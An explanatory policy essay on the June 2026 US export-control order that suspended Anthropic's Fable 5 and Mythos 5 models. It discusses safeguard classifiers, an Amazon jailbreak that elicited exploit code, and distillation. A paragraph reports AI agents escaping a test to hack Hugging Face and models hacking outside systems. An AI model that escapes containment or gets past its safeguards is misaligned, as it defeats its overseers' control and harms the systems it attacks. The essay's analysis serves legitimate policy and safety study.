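# Does dual-use AI capability justify state control wherever a model is built or hosted?

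## Dual-use AI models and the US order of June 2026

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or hostile ones. Governments restrict trade in such technology mainly through export control, which requires a government licence to send an item or know-how abroad or to certain people. In June 2026 the United States applied export control for the first time to the use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, to block foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. Nolan (2026) noted in *A warning from Amazon* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial model already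 in wide public use.

These models were dual-use chiefly because they were skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. An engineer looking for a hole to close in a bank's code and a criminal looking for a way in may send a model nearly the same request, so developers have to decide which requests to allow. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company treats a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, since the user may well be a defender, and a request to build a chain of exploits (working code that turns flaws into a break-in) as plainly harmful. It tries to block both on the model it offers to the public.

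### Weights, remote use and connecting factors

A government's options for controlling a model depend on how people get access to it. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can no longer monitor, filter or stop its use. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A government cannot recall such an open-weight model after its release, because no order can reach every copy.

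Most people instead use the strongest American models remotely, by sending prompts to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a remote user of Anthropic's models never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The developer can also refuse a request, close an account or shut down the whole service. But a rival can still copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which involves asking the model a massive number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

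Jurisdictional control is a state's claim of legal authority to permit, restrict or forbid access to a model. The claim must rest on a connecting factor, which is a fact that ties the model or its user to the state. There are five candidates. A state may claim authority because the servers that run the model are on its territory. It may use the user's nationality, and treat foreigners differently from its own citizens wherever they are. It may rely on ownership, because the company behind the model is incorporated at home or belongs to people there. It may attach conditions to the use of chips that its own firms designed or made. Or it may regulate any model with a certain dangerous capability, whoever owns it and wherever it runs.

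The June order combined several of these. Officials said they chose the two models for their capabilities, and an American company made them. But the order permitted or barred users based on nationality and destination.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had treated its Mythos models as dangerous from the start. In April 2026 it gave the first of them only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch holes in their own software before attackers found them. The programme began with 12 American partners and added some 40 US software companies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), and the administration then approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

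Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were already poor because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Only vetted Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic's systems passed certain kinds of questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

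Fable 5's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the model from answering if the request or the output looks harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests it knew were probably innocent, to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. It also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, by the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

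A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The mildest jailbreaks only get the model to do harmless work that a cautious filter would have stopped. More serious ones unlock a single harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic had said openly that it thought perfect resistance was impossible and that it expected someone to find one eventually.

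By Thursday 11 June, researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and supplies it with computing power, told Anthropic what it had found. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter that day during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of frontier models from all laboratories.

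At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is less clear who prompted Amazon's researchers to begin their work. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan relays this report but could not establish whether it is true.

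People briefed on the discussions told the New York Times that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, citing a national security concern without defining it (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic asked for details and kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

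Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted the passages quoted here. Lutnick told Anthropic that, "until further notice", it must apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

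The order was an is-informed letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs dual-use export controls, had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technology and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. One of Anthropic's customers challenged that legal basis in court on 23 June.

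Lutnick's wording also covered people inside the United States, because he expressly included deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, which US law treats as an export to that person's home country. An Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's head office therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Delhi did. The wording appears not to have covered green card holders (lawful permanent residents), although the New York Times described them as covered. Lutnick used the term "foreign person", and the export rules' definition of that term, which the Harvard Law Review essay cites, excludes them.

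The order still allowed American citizens to use both models, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and the company risked prosecution if it served foreigners without a licence. Blocking connections from abroad would not have solved the problem, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a foreign student in Boston. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone, while Anthropic's other models remained available.

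### The exemption and the withdrawal

Talks began at once, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote again to say that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes this permission and reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The annex covered around 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Anthropic described them as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

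Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before the version with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. That sequence makes little sense as a ranking of the two products by danger, and more sense if officials cared about who would use them. They could name every organisation that would get Mythos 5, but nobody could name the users of Fable 5. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, likewise took the continued restriction as a sign of wariness about making the technology generally available, even with limits.

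Also on 26 June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced a restricted first release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although no licence requirement applied. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. Two weeks earlier, one person familiar with events had told Axios that the Anthropic letter amounted to a de facto licensing regime because no company would now defy the White House. OpenAI's release is some evidence for that view.

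Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said he did so because Anthropic had undertaken to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is odd because the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June asked companies only for voluntary reviews. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for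 its other partners, including foreign ones.

The technical change behind the settlement was modest. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it succeeds in over 99% of cases, but that figure measures resistance to one specific technique, not how Fable 5 would fare against a new one. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both sets "extraordinarily strong".

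The account of CAISI's view of the safeguards comes from Anthropic, which built them. If Anthropic has reported that view correctly, the finding about the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because they were in force when the same department ordered the models withdrawn. The New York Times's sources similarly said that the department's own review and testing of Fable had found no significant concerns.

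Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments on the day the controls ended:

- Before it broadly releases a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
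- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard of security and evaluation for the whole industry.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools (its "uplift"), how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it. Anthropic has an interest in the uplift criterion, because by its own account Amazon's finding would score low on it. But in June nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and the company and the officials spent much of the fortnight arguing about it.

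### Disputed facts

The two sides disagree first about whether the government had cleared Fable 5 for release. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a person close to the company told Reuters the same in a story the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source close to Anthropic said only that the company had notified the government several times of the planned date and nobody had objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had described the launch as the first test case for the new executive order. The order gave the government no formal power to approve a release, so there may have been no single act of approval for either side to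 cite.

The accounts differ much more about the jailbreak itself. According to the government's version in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that the flaws it uncovered were few and minor, and other public models could also find them. Anthropic's own accounts differ slightly. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account.

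The outside evidence on this point favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's research and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work and no jailbreak. Anthropic gave her the paper, which is a reason for some caution. Several officials also told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, which is stronger evidence because they had little to gain by saying so. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wrote in late July that the technical details remained unclear, as did whether any third party had validated them.

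Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, and another source said the company at first flatly denied that there was any real issue. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a White House official's remark to Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging. One official told Fox Business that when the government telephoned that Friday, the company claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People close to Anthropic deny the retreat story and say executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They also insist that the company never declined to fix anything and that it received only a demand to pull the model, with no details of what was wrong with it.

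Some of the disagreement comes from the two sides describing the same events differently. About four hours passed between the call at 1:15 and the letter at 5:21. During the afternoon Anthropic's executives argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, and they left Fable 5 running. An official who believed the threat was grave could fairly call that a refusal, and an executive who had seen no evidence could fairly call it a discussion. Their accounts of when the talks began are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the talks had already gone on for hours early on Friday, while Anthropic's side says the first call was in the early afternoon.

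Reports about China need the most caution. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House found out, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Nolan's summary goes slightly further, describing a suspicion that the group had used the same jailbreak Amazon found, which Albergotti's article does not say.

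A separate, better-attested dispute concerned a customer. A few weeks before the order, the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with what it called direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party was using Mythos. The Washington Post identified the organisation as a South Korean telecommunications firm, one of roughly 50 late additions to the Glasswing list. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which replied that there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic's side confirms that the government asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company and says it did so promptly, but denies that anyone threatened export controls. Both sides therefore agree that a customer lost access, but the customer's alleged ties to the party are unproven.

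The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The New York Times's sources said that NSA officials took no part in Friday's decision, but both reports can be true. If the Post is right, Amazon's finding had more to do with when the order was issued than why.

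Officials and critics have explained the order in different ways, and their explanations call for different remedies. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, which points towards screening customers. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix a fault in its safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a matter of weeks. No repair by Anthropic could have met that condition. An official also told Axios that the same reasoning would apply to any later model of equal strength, and that no rival's model had yet reached that level. Critics suspected retaliation for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, though Pete Hegseth,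 the defence secretary, welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

The settlement of 30 June, a new filter and a set of promises, fits Sacks's explanation best. It does not show that his explanation was the actual reason for the order, because the government gave Anthropic its evidence orally and ended the matter by private letter. As the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) observed in August, officials have published no standard for what triggered the order or what justified ending it.

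## The case for control wherever a model is built or hosted

Officials never set out the whole argument for the June order in one place. It comes from letters, social media posts and testimony, and from analysts who share the government's worry even when they dislike its methods. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale, or do research of military value, is both a security asset and a hazard.
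2. The harm crosses borders, so the location of the server does not limit who gets hurt.
3. Nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.
4. Private safeguards can fail, and a company should not be the final judge of its own.
5. A state may act on the companies and people it can reach, even if others stay out of reach.

Supporters conclude that a state may restrict access to such a model wherever someone builds or hosts it.

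### 1. Asset and hazard

The Trump administration treated frontier models as both useful and dangerous within a week. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) praised a presidential memorandum of 5 June that commits the government to using the most capable AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two frontier models as a danger. David Sacks defended the restriction partly by saying that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026).

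Hostile states had already used weaker models. *America's Endangered AI* (2026) describes how Chinese operators used Anthropic's models in 2025 against around 30 companies, agencies and institutions, with little human involvement. OpenAI reported the same year that Iranian hackers had tried to use language models for phishing and malware.

The evidence on military research is thinner. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several kinds of defence article whose technical data the US government restricts. The testers asked plain questions without any jailbreak, and in at least one category every model produced information that probably falls under those restrictions. But nobody built anything to check the answers, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* acknowledges.

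One objection is that the same skill helps defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the June restrictions, according to Reuters. Even Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in September that AI had only "dragged to the surface" flaws that people had neglected for decades and had not created a new set of security problems (Starks (2026), in *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

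The administration's reply is about timing. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes the administration's strategy after the first Mythos model as a window of opportunity, in which American companies and agencies would fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. A model is most dangerous before the flaws it can find have been patched. This is a good reason to give defenders a head start, but it holds only until they have patched those flaws.

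It may expire more slowly outside cybersecurity. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a large enough American lead could give defenders the advantage in cyberspace. He told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he is more worried about biology, because defences there are physical and take time to put in place.

### 2. Harm across borders

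A person in one country can use a model hosted in a second to break into a hospital's computers in a third. As Just Security points out, a foreign user may be able to extract restricted technical information through a website or programming interface, without having the model's weights. A chat also leaves much less independent evidence than a shipment or a meeting.

On 15 November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, meant to stop people from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule concerns chips and servers rather than models, but it rests on the same idea that moving a machine abroad should not change who may use it.

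This reasoning gives every threatened state the same interest in control. If the risk to American hospitals entitles the United States to control a model hosted in Frankfurt, the risk to German hospitals seems to entitle Germany to control one hosted in Virginia. Supporters can accept overlapping claims, which are normal in criminal law. For example, the state where a fraudster works and the state where the victims live may both prosecute. But in that case, cross-border harm shows only that server location is a poor limit on control, and leaves open which state should prevail when their claims conflict.

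### 3. The irreversibility argument

A government can lift a mistaken restriction on a model, as Lutnick did after 18 days, but it may be unable to undo the result of wrongly permitting one, because attackers will have kept whatever they got from it. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive for this reason. In her reading, caution means "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later" (Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*).

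Comparing expected costs shows how much this asymmetry can justify. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the damage it would do, *e* the share of that damage an order would prevent, and *C* the cost of the order. The order is worth making if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 1,000 times *C* and the order would prevent half the damage, officials should act on any chance above 1 in 500 that the danger is real, which is far short of proof.

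The result depends heavily on the numbers, and critics dispute two of them. First, they say *C* is larger than it looks. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's willingness to remove America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign use undercut its own programme for exporting American AI. Foreign customers will remember such an order even if officials withdraw it within a day.

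Critics also doubt *e*, the share of damage that an order prevents. Anthropic's model ran on servers the company controlled, and Anthropic switched it off within about five hours of the letter. Hosted access is much easier to revoke than published weights, which weakens the argument from irreversibility. Supporters reply that switching off a model does not recall the answers it has already given. Users keep any exploit they have obtained, and a rival can train its own model on the output. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, alleged in July that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had distilled Fable to develop its K3 model. OpenAI said on 30 September that Moonshot was also linked to a coordinated campaign against OpenAI's models (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). An essay on distillation in Just Security argues that the government has an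 interest, separate from the companies', in keeping copied abilities away from China's military and intelligence services.

Even a perfect order would not stay effective for long. In Sytsma's model (*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, 2026), a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth having. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, said in April that people should prepare for capabilities like those of Mythos to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months" (WIRED's *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*).

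Cairncross said in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", in a race where it is much harder to catch up after falling behind. McGuire adds that a government needs time to write sensible rules, and that one without a comfortable lead will write them in a panic, as he thinks happened with the June order. Delay is a respectable aim, but it is justified only if somebody uses the time. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep models from bad actors may take money and attention away from repairing the systems those actors would attack. The irreversibility argument therefore supports a temporary order paired with a repair programme more strongly than it supports an open-ended order.

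### 4. Who judges the safeguards

In June the administration's public case rested mainly on this premise. Sacks wrote that officials had made a "reasonable safety request" and had imposed the control "reluctantly". A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and that officials did not trust the company after their dealings with it. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, questioned Anthropic's motives in a post that ANI reported: "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation." Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, so it did have a financial reason to keep selling its best product.

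Later events supported the premise better than the jailbreak had. In July OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models hacked outside systems. The developers had failed to contain their own systems, and no foreign customer was involved. These incidents strongly support outside supervision of AI companies, but they give little support to a rule about who their customers are.

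Anthropic accepts much of this premise. Rozenshtein recalls that, days before the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable. Amodei also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Loveless concludes that the two sides disagree about how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall, who decides, and on what evidence.

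But a company's bias does not make the government a good judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He also said that there had been no interagency review, because the law did not require one for this kind of letter, and that assessing models was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department (S&P Global (2026)). According to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, a senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. If true, that would be important evidence, but officials did not publish it.

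Cairncross himself has warned about the government as a judge. He said on 1 October that once it enters the field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that "it is difficult to reverse that". New powers of control can therefore also be hard to withdraw, which somewhat weakens the asymmetry behind the irreversibility argument.

McGuire proposes having the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency test models rigorously, in cooperation with the developers, and fixing problems as they appear. He notes that models are harder to jailbreak than they were a year or two ago, and thinks the risk could become very low. Under his proposal, the company would not make the final decision, and no single department would control everything. The proposal would also apply to models regardless of who uses them.

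### 5. Acting within reach

A state may control exports from its own territory even if it cannot stop every evasion. Abby Warren, the president's nominee for a senior post at BIS, told senators in July that such controls help ensure that America's most sensitive technologies do not contribute to "the military modernization or strategic ambitions of our adversaries" (IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026)). The United States also has unusually broad reach over AI. In June McGuire, speaking of American companies, counted only three that mattered at the frontier.

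CEPA, a Washington think tank, disputes that picture. It counts at least four other developers with equal or nearly equal capabilities, and considers the belief in an American monopoly one of the greatest flaws in export control practice. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they favour regulating it at home.

Supporters can reply that partial control still slows some adversaries, and that allies who lose access have nowhere better to go. McGuire expects a tiered system like the one for advanced weapons, with the US government and leading American companies getting access first and close allies after them. But he concedes that such control only works if every company making models at the dangerous level is within US jurisdiction and cooperates, and Chinese companies are outside that jurisdiction. A state's right to act on those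 within its reach does not depend on reaching everyone, but the usefulness of acting largely does, and it shrinks as foreign developers catch up.

### From national security to control everywhere

Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that a particular state may control a model everywhere. Governments can say that many things matter to national security. Scholars of international relations use the word "securitisation" for the process by which that label comes to excuse measures a government could not otherwise defend, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June directive may be the start of this process for the AI industry. Strong encryption is a precedent, because its continuing importance to national security did not make controls on it workable. The United States classified it as a munition and spent years trying to keep it inside the country, but eventually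 failed, as ISACA recounts in a sponsored post.

Supporters must still show that control would prevent a worthwhile share of the harm, given the alternatives available to users. A related question is whether a model must add to what existing tools can do before it counts as a hazard. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that if merely having a sensitive capability is enough, nearly every frontier model qualifies.

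Supporters of such control must also show that no narrower measure would be enough. The June dispute ended with a new filter and a list of promises, which are much narrower than a worldwide shutdown. An official could answer that Anthropic agreed to them only because of the shutdown, and there is no way to test that claim.

The state needs legal authority over the conduct it restricts, as well as an interest in it, and a reason why that authority belongs to it rather than to another state with the same fears. For Anthropic the reason is easy to find, since an American company remains subject to American law even if it rents servers in Frankfurt. No similar reason applies to a model that a French company trains in Paris and runs there for French customers. To control that model, the United States would have to rely on the American chips in the data centre, or claim that a dangerous capability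 gives it authority over anyone who has it. The five premises therefore support control wherever an American model is hosted much better than they support control wherever any model is built.

A government that claims authority over a model based on its capability alone should expect other governments to do the same. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that China is considering tighter export controls on its own most advanced models. That would be an ordinary use of its power over Chinese companies. Americans would be more concerned if Beijing claimed the same power over a model in California because the model could break into Chinese networks.

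Allied governments agree that frontier AI is a matter of national security but have not followed the United States in concluding that this justifies state control. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power" in October (Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). His government's next announced step, on 13 October, was to renew a partnership with Canada to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office (2026), in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*). Shortly before, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. Britain was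 reportedly preparing to call for international regulation.

### Nationality as a quick proxy

Officials who wanted to act on 12 June also had little time to decide whom to shut out. They wanted to know whether each user worked for a hostile intelligence service, but account information can't show that. Nationality was a substitute already available in law.

US export rules have long taken account of a recipient's nationality and location. According to Just Security, sending information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while giving the same information to a South African in the United States may raise a deemed-export question, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could write a letter in these terms the same afternoon. A rule that sorted users by intentions or hacking skill would have needed new definitions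 and a way to apply them.

The proxy also fits the fear that Lutnick stated, since people who work for Chinese or Russian military intelligence are overwhelmingly foreign. They could quite easily evade a list of forbidden countries by disguising their location or working through a front company in Malaysia or Germany. A licence requirement for all foreigners everywhere closes those routes in theory. It also lets officials exclude all foreigners at first and then admit those they have checked. The exemption of 26 June did the latter by restoring access for approved organisations and their foreign employees.

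All of this makes nationality a convenient test for the official drafting the letter, but it was much harder for the company to apply because it did not know its users' citizenship. ISACA's post notes that a restriction by place is technically simpler. The government also had warning that the test could hurt business in the United States. McGuire says the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls for that reason.

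He would still limit access to American models, and thinks this is probably necessary now because Chinese laboratories use those models to speed up their own research. But he would aim the limits at China and Chinese companies worldwide, a narrower target than all foreigners and closer to the users Lutnick said he feared. The best defence of the nationality rule is that officials had a few hours and this was the broadest barrier the law let them impose immediately. That defence applies to the first few days, and weakens with each week in which officials could have written a more precise rule.

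## The case against control by nationality or server location

Most critics of the June order accept that a model like Mythos 5 can do serious harm, but they object to deciding who may use it by nationality or server location. Three days after the order, the legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026) that the hazard lies in what the model can do and how somebody misuses it, "not in the passport of the person at the keyboard".

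### Too wide and too narrow

The order let in some dangerous people and kept out a great many harmless ones. Abiri and Kochenov give an example of each. A malicious American can turn a vulnerability scanner into a weapon as easily as any foreigner can, and the order left him free to try. The order also shut out a French safety researcher in Anthropic's own laboratory, who threatens nobody.

Under the deemed-export rule, as Abiri and Kochenov put it, the border travels with the foreigner. Server location is no better than nationality as a test of danger, because a hosted model can do harm in any country wherever it runs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there are physical goods to follow. Officials can record a machine's serial number, assess the building where the buyer stores it and visit later to see how the buyer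 uses it. A customer of a hosted model has only an account, and cheap commercial software can make the connection appear to come from another country. An American can also query the model and forward the answers abroad.

Servers still matter for enforcement because a government can enforce a rule only if a company or machine is within its reach. Michael Aaron Cody argues that controls on chips have slowed China because chips are heavy and few firms make them, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026)). That is true of weights that someone has published or stolen, but Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights under its control and could switch the model off. Critics argue that having a company or machine within reach does not help a government identify which users are dangerous.

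Supporters of the order can reply that an imperfect proxy may still reduce risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign, and that 1,000 users intend serious harm, 900 of them foreign. If half of those 900 get round the rule, it still stops 450 dangerous people, but it also shuts out about 60 million harmless ones, or about 133,000 for each dangerous one. Officials might reasonably accept that trade-off if each of the 450 could cripple a power grid, but would be foolish to accept it if most of them could get the same help from another model the next day.

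The example also assumes that all dangerous foreigners are equally good at evasion, which is unlikely. Lutnick was worried about foreign military intelligence, and an intelligence service can recruit an American or buy an American's account much more easily than a small-time criminal. A nationality rule therefore probably stops more small-time criminals than intelligence agents.

Some supporters of control by nationality thought this version went too far. Chris McGuire, who wants to keep Chinese companies away from American models, called the across-the-board restriction "highly questionable" and its deemed-export part "just absurd", in posts cited by the law firm Steptoe. He objected to the number of nationalities covered. A shorter list of countries would resolve that objection but not Abiri and Kochenov's.

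A rule about capability can be too broad as well. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". Cody recounts that the definitions also covered penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Security researchers and software firms protested, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule. A capability test would let the French researcher back into her laboratory, but officials would still have to write a definition that separates attack from defence.

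### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, sent Lutnick and Sean Cairncross *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026). Reuters reported the appeal when it had about 80 signatories, and SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, summarised their main argument as a warning that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

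The signatories agreed that AI had made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at both but "not uniquely good", and many signatories used other models, some of them open, for security work every day. As they understood the research behind the order, someone had pointed the model at a piece of code and asked whether it was insecure. Any model meant to write secure code must be able to answer that question. They added that other models, including a Chinese one, could do the same, and that China's government probably had better systems than it had made public.

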